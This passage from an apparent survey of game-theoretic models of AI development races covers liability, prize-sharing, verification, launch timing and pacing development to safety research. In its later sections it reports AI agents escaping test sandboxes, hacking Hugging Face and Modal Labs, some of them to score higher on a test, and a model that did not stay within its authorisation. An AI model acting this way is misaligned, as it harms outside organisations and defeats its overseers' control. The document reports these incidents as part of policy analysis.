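| 0.4 | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.476 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 0.49 | 55.6 | 24.0 |

At S*, all three thresholds coincide, so the suicide region disappears and nobody deploys at an expected loss. Sharing works better than liability in this respect, but the shares have to be almost equal. Giving the follower a fifth of the prize barely raises the preemption threshold, and it widens the suicide region because the leader then needs a larger prize to break even.

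A share slightly above S* creates the opposite problem, excessive delay. At S = 0.49, the leader would profit from deploying once V passed 24, but until V reaches 55.6, each state would rather let the other pay the cost of deployment and collect nearly half the prize. At an equal split, neither state ever wants to deploy first. Tan defends some excess delay as a safety margin, since postponed benefits are finite and recoverable while ruin is not. The delay is harder to justify if the technology would save many lives or if D is much smaller than feared.

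Combining the remedies makes each less extreme. If the follower gets 40 per cent of the prize, the liability needed to reach the planner's threshold falls from 200 to 32, and the leader's expected loss at that threshold falls from 10 to 1.6.

Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, but this faces the enforcement problem that Bova and colleagues raise. Money is also easier to divide than military dominance. If a state expects its rival to keep military dominance and share only the profits, S remains low however generous the treaty is.

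### Monitoring the rival

Tan's third proposal is verification, for example by monitoring computing hardware and requiring independent safety audits. If a state can confirm that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it no longer has to fear preemption. It can wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself, which raises the relevant threshold in the example from 1.1 to 12.2. In the analysis of trust, verification raises w, so it can support restraint even when both states can deploy, provided it shows that neither is preparing to.

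Near the end of a race, better information may have the reverse effect, because a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan calls this breakout instability and recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that a state that sees it is losing has less to fear. The liability scheme also depends on verification.

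## Two firms timing a product launch under safety risk

The ruin in Tan's race is irreversible and shared, but a company can often withdraw a faulty AI product, and the failure may help its rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this kind of launch in *AI Safety and Competition*. They find that competition can make firms launch too early, but also too late.

Their model has two periods. A firm can launch in the first period, or test its product privately and decide in the second. The product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns the firm 1 in each period and gives consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe product causes harm of D, and the firm pays L of that in liability. The firm then withdraws the product and the harm stops. Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, and it detects an unsafe one with probability β. Second-period payoffs count δ times as much as first-period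 ones.

### One firm on its own

A firm with no competitors compares two expected payoffs:

- Launch at once: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL
- Test first: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L], or zero if this is negative and the firm never launches

Suppose δ and L are both 1 and tests catch 80 per cent of unsafe products. The firm launches at once if λ is below 56 per cent, tests first if λ is between 56 and 83 per cent, and never launches if λ is higher. When λ is between 50 and 56 per cent, the firm launches even though it expects to lose money in the first period, because a launch shows for certain whether the product is safe. If tests caught fewer than half of unsafe products, the firm would never test.

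A social planner faces the same choice with 1 + C in place of the firm's profit of 1, and D in place of L. If D = (1 + C)L, each of the planner's payoffs is the firm's payoff multiplied by 1 + C, so the two always agree on timing. This condition is the same as

(D − L)/L = C/1.

The left side is the harm the firm doesn't pay for, relative to its liability, and the right side is the benefit it doesn't collect, relative to its profit. If C is 1 and D is 10, the correct liability is 5. A firm that pays only 1 launches at once at any λ below 56 per cent, although the planner would do so only below 20 per cent. A firm that pays the full 10 is too cautious, launching at once only below 11 per cent, because it bears all the harm but receives half the benefit.

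### The gain from going first

Two firms that launch at the same time split the market and any liability. If only one launches in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market (a share k) after the other enters. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to user data, the firm's use of its own models in its research, and customers' switching costs.

The two products' risks have a correlation of ρ, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe). The probability that both are safe is

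(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

Choi and colleagues focus on products that lose money on average in their first period, since otherwise both firms should launch immediately. If tests are perfect, an early launch also teaches the firms nothing extra, so together they do best by waiting. But a firm that launches alone gains k − ½ of the second-period market whenever both products are safe. Its expected gain from launching first is therefore δ(k − ½) times the probability above.

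If the gain exceeds the expected first-period loss, each firm launches regardless of what its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is between half the loss and the full loss, the game is a stag hunt. A firm then launches only if its rival does, because launching together halves the loss. If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

Correlation between the products' safety risks strengthens the temptation to launch early. When the risks are independent, a firm with a safe product often finds that its rival's is unsafe, and it gets the whole market without launching early. A head start matters only if both products are safe, which is more likely when the risks are correlated. If λ is 55 per cent, δ and L are 1 and k is 0.8, the first-period loss is 0.10, while the gain from preemptive entry is 0.06 with independent risks and 0.135 with perfectly correlated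 ones. The gain exceeds the loss once ρ passes about 0.53, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer in all three datasets it examines. Models from the same company or with the same architecture make more similar errors, but even after controlling for these factors, more accurate models share more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Shared wrong answers on test questions are only indirect evidence about shared catastrophic faults, and neither result gives a value for ρ.

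### Waiting for the rival to find out

Correlation also gives a firm a reason to hold back. If the products are alike, a rival's launch shows whether the firm's own product is safe, at the rival's expense. When ρ is 1, the launch shows this perfectly, so the firm needs no test of its own.

A firm with a better test learns less from its rival's launch, so it has less reason to wait and watch. Suppose λ is 60 per cent, L is 1 and a firm has a clean test result but sees its rival's product fail. If tests catch 75 per cent of unsafe products, the firm abandons its launch only when ρ is above 0.5. If they catch 95 per cent, it does so only when ρ is above 0.88.

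A firm may also wait, hoping its rival will fail and leave. Choi and colleagues find that too few firms may launch even when the risks are independent, especially if going first brings little advantage. In their main examples, the rival's product is more likely than not to be unsafe, and if it is, the firm that waited would have the market to itself.

### Boundaries and a worked example

The boundaries are simplest when ρ and δ are both 1. Let r be the expected liability from a launch divided by its expected profit in one period, λL/(1 − λ). Rearranging the paper's formulas gives three conditions:

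- The firms do best jointly by launching at once when r < 1/β².
- A firm gains by launching against a rival that waits when r < (2k + 1)/(1 + β²).
- A firm gains by launching against a rival that launches when r < 2k.

(These assume that tests are good enough for a firm with a clean result to launch in the second period.)

All three boundaries coincide when β² = 1/(2k). If the first firm keeps 80 per cent of the market, this happens when the test catches 79 per cent of unsafe products. With a better test, the joint boundary is the lowest of the three, so firms can launch when they should wait. A worse test makes it the highest, and firms can then delay a launch they should make.

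The table shows one firm's expected payoff when k = 0.8 and L = 1, as a percentage of what a lone firm earns from a safe product in one period.

| | λ = 55%, β = 95% | λ = 60%, β = 95% | λ = 63%, β = 75% | λ = 75%, β = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 19.8 | 17.1 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| Launches alone | 26.0 | 12.0 | 3.6 | −30.0 |
| Both launch | 17.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 | −12.5 |
| Waits while rival launches | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
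| Equilibrium | Both launch | Both launch or both wait | Both wait | Both wait |

At 55 per cent, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both launch, although both would earn more if neither did, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. At 63 per cent, with the weaker test, the dilemma is reversed. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both launched. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. At 75 per cent, both firms wait, and they earn more than if both launched.

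They find the same order when they let correlation and test quality vary, with L and δ still at 1. As λ rises from 50 per cent, the possible distortion changes at two points:

- **Race to the bottom:** λ below 2k/(2k + 1)
- **Insufficient entry:** λ between 2k/(2k + 1) and √3 − 1, or about 73 per cent
- **No distortion:** λ above √3 − 1

The first boundary is 62 per cent when k is 0.8 and 55 per cent when k is 0.6, so a smaller first-mover advantage narrows the range in which the firms race and widens the range in which they wait too long.

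The problems in these regimes arise only for some combinations of test quality and correlation. For example, when λ is 63 per cent and correlation is perfect, both firms wrongly wait only if tests catch between about 73 and 77 per cent of unsafe products. The regimes also rest on the assumption that when there are two equilibria, the firms reach the one they prefer.

Few companies would launch a product they thought more likely than not to be unsafe. The probabilities are this high only because the example sets the liability equal to one period's profit. If the liability is instead 19 times the profit, with perfect correlation and 95 per cent tests, both firms launch against their joint interest when λ is between 5.5 and 6.7 per cent. Between 6.7 and 7.8 per cent, the game is a stag hunt.

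### Fear of missing out

In the second column of the table, at 60 per cent, a firm earns most if both wait. But if it expects its rival to launch, it launches too, since it would earn 10.0 by launching and 8.0 by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. Such races can happen even when risks are independent, and including them greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms may launch too early.

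By the trust formula for a stag hunt, a firm in this example should wait if it thinks there is at least a 28 per cent chance that its rival will too, so waiting is risk-dominant. By the same test, launching is risk-dominant only when λ is between about 58 and 59 per cent, in the lower part of the range with two equilibria. Fear that a rival will launch could plausibly cause a race here only if firms have good reason to expect one.

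In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new AI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This shows that a leading company will sometimes wait after a bad test result. It is weaker evidence about the fear of missing out, because a firm in the two-firm model always waits after a bad result, and its harder choice is whether to test at all while a rival might launch.

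### What is best for the public

A planner who counts consumers and everyone harmed never wants exactly one firm to launch first, except in a tie, because if launching is worth the risk, a second launch adds information. If the harm from an unsafe product is large and the two periods count equally, the planner wants both firms to wait. In that case, a race that hurts the firms also hurts the public.

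Insufficient entry is less clearly a public problem. At a λ of 63 per cent in the example, early launches would benefit society only if D were less than about 1.04(1 + C). The liability of 1 would be right if D were exactly 1 + C, so if harm is even 5 per cent higher, the firms' reluctance to launch early is good for everyone else.

To correct the firms' incentives, Choi and colleagues recommend first setting liability at D/(1 + C), which is less than the full harm, so that the firms' joint interest matches the public's. Tan's rule instead charges a deployer twice the damage to each state. Their second step is to reduce the first-mover advantage or the similarity of the firms' products, so that competition doesn't lead the firms to act against their joint interest.

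In the race at 55 per cent, cutting the first firm's market share from 80 to below 66 per cent would make mutual waiting an equilibrium, and cutting it below 61 per cent would make mutual waiting the only equilibrium. Higher liability could do the same, but only if the firms can pay it. Raising L by 12 per cent would make mutual waiting an equilibrium, and raising it by 31 per cent would make it the only one, while firms with clean tests would still launch later.

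Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the first-mover advantage through public support for open-source and open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They also want academic researchers to have more computing power and data to explore different approaches. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives another reason to fund a variety of designs. If the dominant design proves harmful, regulators need an alternative developed enough to replace it. But the evidence on shared errors suggests that variety may be hard to achieve, since even models from different companies grow more alike as they improve.

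If these measures are too weak, Choi and colleagues say governments may need to regulate launches directly according to risk, as the European Union's AI Act does. A regulator can forbid a premature launch without having to change what either firm expects of the other. The regulator must still judge the risk and the quality of the tests, but the firms know more about both.

Sharing test results might also help. In the model, each firm keeps its results private, so a single mistaken clean result can put an unsafe product on the market. With perfectly correlated risks and tests that are 95 per cent accurate, the chance that at least one of two patient firms launches an unsafe product is almost 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single firm. If the two firms pooled their results and either could stop both launches, the chance would fall to 0.25 per cent.

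At 63 per cent, pooling would raise each firm's payoff from 4.7 to 16.5 if both wait. Waiting would then be best for the firms jointly, and the problem of insufficient entry would disappear. In the race at 55 per cent, pooling would raise the payoff from mutual waiting only from 19.8 to 22.4, still less than the 26.0 from launching alone. These figures assume that the two tests miss faults independently, so pooling would help less if both tests tended to miss the same faults.

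### When a launch cannot be undone

Choi and colleagues assume that withdrawing a product ends the harm. This may be true of a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, but it isn't true of an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Their proposal to support open-weight AI could therefore weaken the assumption that their case for learning through launches depends on.

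Irreversible harm makes firms more careful only to the extent that they pay for it. Suppose an unsafe product launched in the first period causes harm again in the second, and the firm pays both times. In the race at 55 per cent, launching alone then brings −29 instead of 26, and launching together brings −10 instead of 17.5. Waiting becomes the dominant strategy, so the firms no longer race. But if the firm pays only once, perhaps because it is bankrupt, its payoffs don't change, so the firms still race and the harm to the public doubles.

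Testing is also harmless in the model, but recent incidents show that it can cause harm. CBS News reports that two OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

### Learning from use or from time

Whether delay is wise also depends on how people discover harm. Gans models a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. He compares learning from use, where wider adoption makes people more likely to discover harm, with "lab learning", where research reveals it without any adoption.

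Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally weighted periods, but may also cause harm of 2 per period. If nobody can learn whether AI is harmful, the planner adopts it fully when the chance of harm is below 50 per cent and otherwise not at all. If people learn from use and can reverse adoption, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 67 per cent chance of harm. The limit is the same for a single firm without tests in Choi and colleagues' model.

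If adoption is irreversible, learning from use moves both optimists and pessimists towards the middle. At a 40 per cent chance of harm, the planner adopts AI in three-quarters of its possible uses instead of all of them, to limit the damage if the news is bad. At 52 per cent, it adopts AI in just under half of them instead of none, in order to learn. Above about 55 per cent, it doesn't adopt AI at all. (These figures follow from Gans's payoffs, because some of the formulas printed in the draft contain errors.)

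Lab learning has no effect on the planner's early adoption if adoption is reversible, and can only delay it if adoption is irreversible. Gans thinks laboratories work well for products such as drugs, but may miss harms that depend on how people respond, as with a new social media algorithm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a stronger case for delay, because in their model people learn about the danger simply by waiting. A new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors of the economy cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever happen. In their example, that chance starts at 20 per cent. By their formula, it falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

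The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. A better technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities and its future benefits are large enough to justify waiting. This is true only when a disaster's damage to a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

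Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they ignore part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but a single tax across all sectors might not, because the most harmful uses may be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could damage democracy while enriching social media companies. They suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record in other sectors.

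Their long delays depend on the assumption that learning doesn't require adoption. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread use, but accept that society might learn more from early adoption in a few sectors.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning when a technology is irreversible. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows. A company that takes risks more readily than society will go slower than the cap only if it has a good reason to be careful, and its caution then benefits society too. The cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, and it is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

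Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single company. In the race between two firms, a cap that stopped both from launching in the first period would give them the outcome they prefer, but a cap on only one would let its rival launch first and keep most of the market.

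## Two firms adjusting their speed as safety research advances

The firms in Choi and colleagues' model can only choose when to launch. AI developers can also slow down a little, watch what their rivals do and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026; MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists an October version). In their model, restraint means keeping development in step with safety research, as several 2026 proposals recommend.

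Two firms develop AI, each at a speed between 0 and 1 that it can change at any moment. Capability is measured in years of progress at full speed. The safety threshold, the highest safe capability, rises by g units a year. Since g is less than 1, a firm that stays at full speed eventually exceeds the threshold.

A disaster cannot happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster may happen at any time, with a yearly risk of λ that may grow with that firm's distance above the threshold. The less capable firm adds nothing to this risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

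A firm's profit is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

When both firms move at full speed, each firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate of α a year, and its rival's progress makes that profit shrink at a rate of β. Since α is larger than β, each firm's profit still grows, at a rate of α − β.

### Racing and pacing strategies

Fudenberg and Koh begin with Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the two firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold, not on how the firms got there. Each firm's strategy must also be a best reply to the other's at every possible combination of capabilities and threshold, including those the firms never reach.

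The racing strategy is to go at full speed from every position. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- **Level and below the threshold:** both go at full speed until they reach it.
- **Level and at the threshold:** both go at speed g, so they advance exactly as fast as safety does and run no risk.
- **Level and above the threshold:** both pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that they prefer to race.
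- **One ahead:** the follower goes at full speed until it draws level. The leader does whatever pays best against such a follower, which may mean slowing down to let it catch up or racing on.

The follower's haste is harmless because only the leader's capability affects the risk. That haste also shortens the leader's wait until the two firms can adjust their speed as equals.

### When both firms prefer pacing

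Suppose the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If a firm discounts future profits at a rate of r a year, profits that grow at a rate of x are worth 1/(r − x) times their current yearly level. A yearly risk of losing everything has the same effect as raising r by λ. Starting level at the threshold, each firm therefore expects:

- Both pace: 1/[r − g(α − β)]
- Both race: 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

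Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the risk the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, both firms prefer pacing when the risk exceeds 5 per cent a year.

A risk below this boundary is still dangerous. At 3 per cent a year, two firms that race forever are certain to cause a disaster eventually, after 33 years on average. Both still prefer racing, because faster growth until then is worth more to them than the distant profits they will probably lose. This is a deadlock, so the firms have no reason to coordinate.

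### The three regions of risk

That both firms prefer pacing doesn't guarantee that they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the possible equilibria depend on two boundaries:

- **Only racing:** λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).
- **Racing and pacing:** λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.
- **Only pacing:** λ is above (1 − g)α.

(In the first region, what they rule out is an equilibrium in which level firms pace forever.)

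The lower boundary is the same as in the joint comparison, so pacing is an equilibrium whenever both firms prefer it to racing, and there is no prisoner's dilemma. A firm that stops pacing gains no lead, because its rival sees this immediately and speeds up too. The result is a race between equals, which the firm wants only if it prefers racing to pacing.

The upper boundary applies to a leader at the threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. When both firms slow to speed g, each loses (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress but gets back (1 − g)β because its rival also slows. A leader that slows alone gets nothing back, but it still avoids the whole risk because the frontier stops moving ahead of safety. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile once λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

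A high risk can therefore remove the racing equilibrium here, but not in Abraham and colleagues' game, where a country that holds back while its rival accelerates prevents no damage.

The table uses g = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and r = 0.2, which put the boundaries at 5 and 15 per cent. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit. The third column is for a leader so far ahead that its racing rival never catches up.

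| Yearly risk above the threshold | Both race | Leader paces alone | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

A small lead is enough to make slowing down profitable for the leader. If a leader at the threshold is half a year ahead and slows to speed g, its rival takes a year to catch up. At a risk of 20 per cent, the slowdown raises the leader's expected profit by about 4 per cent, even if both firms race afterwards.

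At 10 per cent, the same slowdown lowers the leader's payoff by about 4 per cent, compared with racing at once, if the rival goes on racing after it catches up. If the rival paces instead, the leader's payoff rises from 5.0 to 6.1. The outcome depends on trust, as in a stag hunt, but in this example the leader needs only a little. It should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that its rival will pace once they are level.

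The size of the middle region depends on β, the harm that each firm's progress does to its rival's profits. If β were zero, the two boundaries would coincide and trust would hardly matter. If β were 1 and α were 1.1, the middle region would stretch from 5 to 55 per cent.

Some company heads describe preferences that fit the middle region. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These answers don't bind either company, and they don't show what either would do if a rival actually slowed down.

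When firms are exactly level, neither can reduce the risk by slowing alone, because the other then sets the frontier. But a firm can fall behind on purpose, which makes its rival the leader and, if the risk is high, gives the rival its own reason to slow down.

### Large leads and late starts

A large lead can prevent pacing in the middle region. At a risk of 10 per cent, a leader at the threshold that is more than about two years ahead races forever, even if its rival would pace after catching up. If the leader slowed down, the rival would need almost four years to catch up, and the leader would lose its whole advantage. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, because it can use its lead to improve safety and still win. Here, the two firms start pacing together only after the lead has gone. At a risk of 20 per cent, a leader at the threshold slows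 down however far ahead it is.

Firms that have gone far beyond the threshold may not pace either. At a risk of 10 per cent, level firms pause only if they are no more than about 1.2 years of progress beyond the threshold. At that distance, safety takes 2.3 years to catch up, and there is a 21 per cent chance of disaster during the pause. If they are further beyond it, both race forever, because the wait would be too long and too dangerous to be worth it. Doubling the risk to 20 per cent extends the limit to about two years of progress but doesn't remove it. So even when pacing is the only equilibrium, it may start too late to prevent a disaster.

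If the risk grows with distance from the threshold, a leader above the threshold may also race for a while before pausing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which this happens even though the risk is just high enough to rule out the racing equilibrium.

### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth when they match its pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent, so pacing becomes the only equilibrium at a risk of 10 per cent.

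If the risk grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety research also has an opposite effect. It makes racing less dangerous because the firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that this never outweighs the first effect if each further step above the threshold adds no more risk than the one before.

Research can have the opposite result if it makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous without raising the threshold. Suppose better emergency measures cut the risk above the threshold from 8 to 4 per cent a year. Firms that were pacing at no risk would now prefer to race at a 4 per cent risk. This is the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe. Whether safety research helps therefore depends partly on whether it raises the safe level of capability or only makes exceeding that level less dangerous.

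Patience, meaning a lower discount rate, does not change the boundaries when the risk is constant. When the risk grows during a race, patient firms are more willing to pace because they care more about the later, more dangerous years. To compare such a race with the boundaries, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing as valuable as it is under the growing risk.

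Suppose the yearly risk starts at zero and rises by one percentage point for each year that the firms race. With a discount rate of 30 per cent, the effective hazard is 3.7 per cent, which is too low for pacing to be an equilibrium. Lowering the discount rate to 20 per cent raises the effective hazard to 5.3 per cent, which is high enough. A firm that needs profits quickly, perhaps to repay its investors, may therefore race when a better-funded firm facing the same danger would not.

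### Threats, and limits on the chance of disaster

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can respond to everything that has happened so far, not just to the current position. They require only that the firms would actually want to carry out any threats they make. (These are subgame perfect equilibria.)

Threats don't make pacing possible at lower risks here, although they do in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game. A firm that never slows down gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it pace when it prefers to race. Firms that see each other clearly also never gain the temporary advantage that punishment offsets in the repeated game.

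When the risk is below the lower boundary and firms discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium that starts with the firms level at the threshold is a permanent race. The discount rate the proof requires depends on β. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, it is more than 120 per cent a year. With α = 0.11 and β = 0.01, which leave the lower boundary unchanged, 11 per cent is enough. The result is therefore much more relevant to firms that do each other little harm than to fierce rivals.

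Fudenberg and Koh also set an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every equilibrium if r exceeds α and g exceeds one half. A firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff. It can sometimes guarantee itself more by pausing and letting its rival take the lead, because a disaster would ruin the rival too, which makes the rival cautious and protects both firms. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that a firm expects less than it can guarantee itself.

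The ceiling can still be high. If g is 0.6, r is 0.4, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, it allows at least a 50 per cent chance of disaster whenever both firms prefer pacing and a race would be that dangerous by the date in question. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an equilibrium this dangerous, though one may not exist.

Cooperation can also be riskier than pacing. In part of the middle region, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other pauses, and both expect more profit than they would from pacing. With the payoffs in the table, this equilibrium exists when the risk is at least 5 per cent but below 10 per cent. Each firm accepts some risk of disaster in return for periods when it is far ahead and very profitable.

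### Progress that rivals cannot see

All these results assume that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In the version with a fixed lag before deployment, new capabilities stay hidden and bring neither profit nor risk until the lag ends.

A firm can now cheat by racing while its rival still believes that both are pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the cheat has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. The rival then races too, but it can only match the cheat's speed, so the lead is permanent. With g = 0.5 and a lag of one year, the lead is half a year.

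The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas with g = 0.5 and r = 0.2. In both columns α − β = 0.1, so both firms prefer pacing once the risk exceeds 5 per cent.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Mild rivalry (α = 0.3, β = 0.2) | Fierce rivalry (α = 1.1, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 months | 7 weeks |
| 10% | 4 years | 7 months |
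| 15% | Any lag | 14 months |

When the lag is longer than this, the prisoner's dilemma returns. If rivalry is mild, a lag of a few months can prevent pacing only when the risk is barely high enough for the firms to want to pace. If rivalry is fierce, the same lag can prevent pacing over a much wider range of risks. Once the risk reaches the upper boundary, (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because even a permanent lead isn't worth the danger.

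When there is a lag, high risk no longer rules out the racing equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test here, requiring only a Nash equilibrium when the firms start level. If its rival is certain to race, a firm that is level with it can't lower the risk by slowing down, so racing is always a best reply.

Firms can therefore benefit from revealing internal progress before they deploy it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could permanently embed an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, to track its internal research. That shortens the lag only if the evaluator can report what it learns to rivals, or at least warn them that the company has sped up.

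The assumption that hidden capabilities are harmless is doubtful, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have gained access to outside systems during testing. If internal development is dangerous from the start, cheating is less profitable, because the cheating firm takes on the risk before it earns anything. But its rival would also face a danger it can't see.

The effect of transparency is less simple in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot restart. If news of a rival's stop arrives after a random delay, each firm would rather stop second, so both may go further than either wants. If the news travels fast enough, they overshoot on average by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

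They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection reduces the loss from stopping first, because the rival soon notices and can follow, but it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest increase in detection speed can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and a larger increase can restore it.

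The need for monitoring may also grow during a long pause. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power keeps growing while both sides hold their capabilities fixed, so a follower that secretly breaks the agreement needs less and less time to overtake the leader. Monitoring has to become faster and more expensive, and its cost can eventually exceed what the two sides gain from cooperating.

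In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, whose capability is frozen. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6. Cheating then helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because a state could use it before either side builds such AI.

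### Limits of the model

With more than two firms, restraint depends heavily on how well they can observe each other. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that their argument for stopping in time works for any number of firms if everyone sees each stop immediately. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms cannot react to each other, and the danger grows with the number of firms. A larger industry probably needs better monitoring to keep its speed in line with safety research, since a single hidden project could start a race.

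The firms in the main model are also identical. Suppose instead that α − β is 0.1 for one firm but 0.3 for the other, perhaps because the second firm can turn new capabilities into products faster. With g = 0.5, the first firm prefers pacing at any risk above 5 per cent, but the second does so only above 15 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the second firm races and the first cannot stop it.

Both firms in the model also know λ and exactly where the safety threshold is. A firm that underestimated λ might race, as in the earlier models, but a mistake about the threshold could be worse. If the firms pace slightly above the true threshold, and the risk is the same however far above it they are, they bear as much risk as in a race but grow more slowly. They could guard against this by staying below their best estimate of the threshold. In the example, a margin of half a year would cost each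 firm about 5 per cent of its profits if both kept to it.

In the model, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. In reality, some of it may require experiments on more capable systems, so it could slow down when the firms do. If g were 0.5 in a race but only 0.2 while the firms paced, they would prefer pacing only at risks above 8 per cent, instead of 5. But firms that slow down could also move staff and computing power into safety research. The model does not include this option, which would raise g and make pacing more attractive.

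The model's most serious omission is the harm to everyone else. Its firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits, even when it stands for human extinction. At a risk of 3 per cent a year, each firm gains about one year's current profit by racing rather than pacing. If the public's losses are discounted at the same 20 per cent a year as the firms' profits, a disaster that cost the public more than about 16 times one firm's yearly profit would outweigh the two firms' combined gain. A global catastrophe would cost far more than that. Customers might benefit from faster progress, which would raise this threshold, but the public could still be much worse off in a race that both firms prefer. Greater trust and transparency would not slow such a race. A government would have to limit the firms' speed or make racing less profitable.

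## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI together

In 2026 several AI companies asked governments to limit how fast the companies could develop AI, and two of them delayed some training without waiting for a law. These events are a rough test of the models, in which restraint depends on how much damage unsafe AI would do, how valuable it is to be first, what rivals are likely to do, and how well anyone can verify what rivals do.

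### From lone pledges to a petition

In February, Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge to pause, and the dispute was about how its rivals were likely to act. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI systems were doing a growing share of the company's AI development. It warned that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but it pledged to slow its own development only if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse.

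On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had found an unauthorised message board during a test, and that around 700 took part in the attack. The agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led Sam Altman to pause OpenAI's training and to say the world might have to pace AI development.

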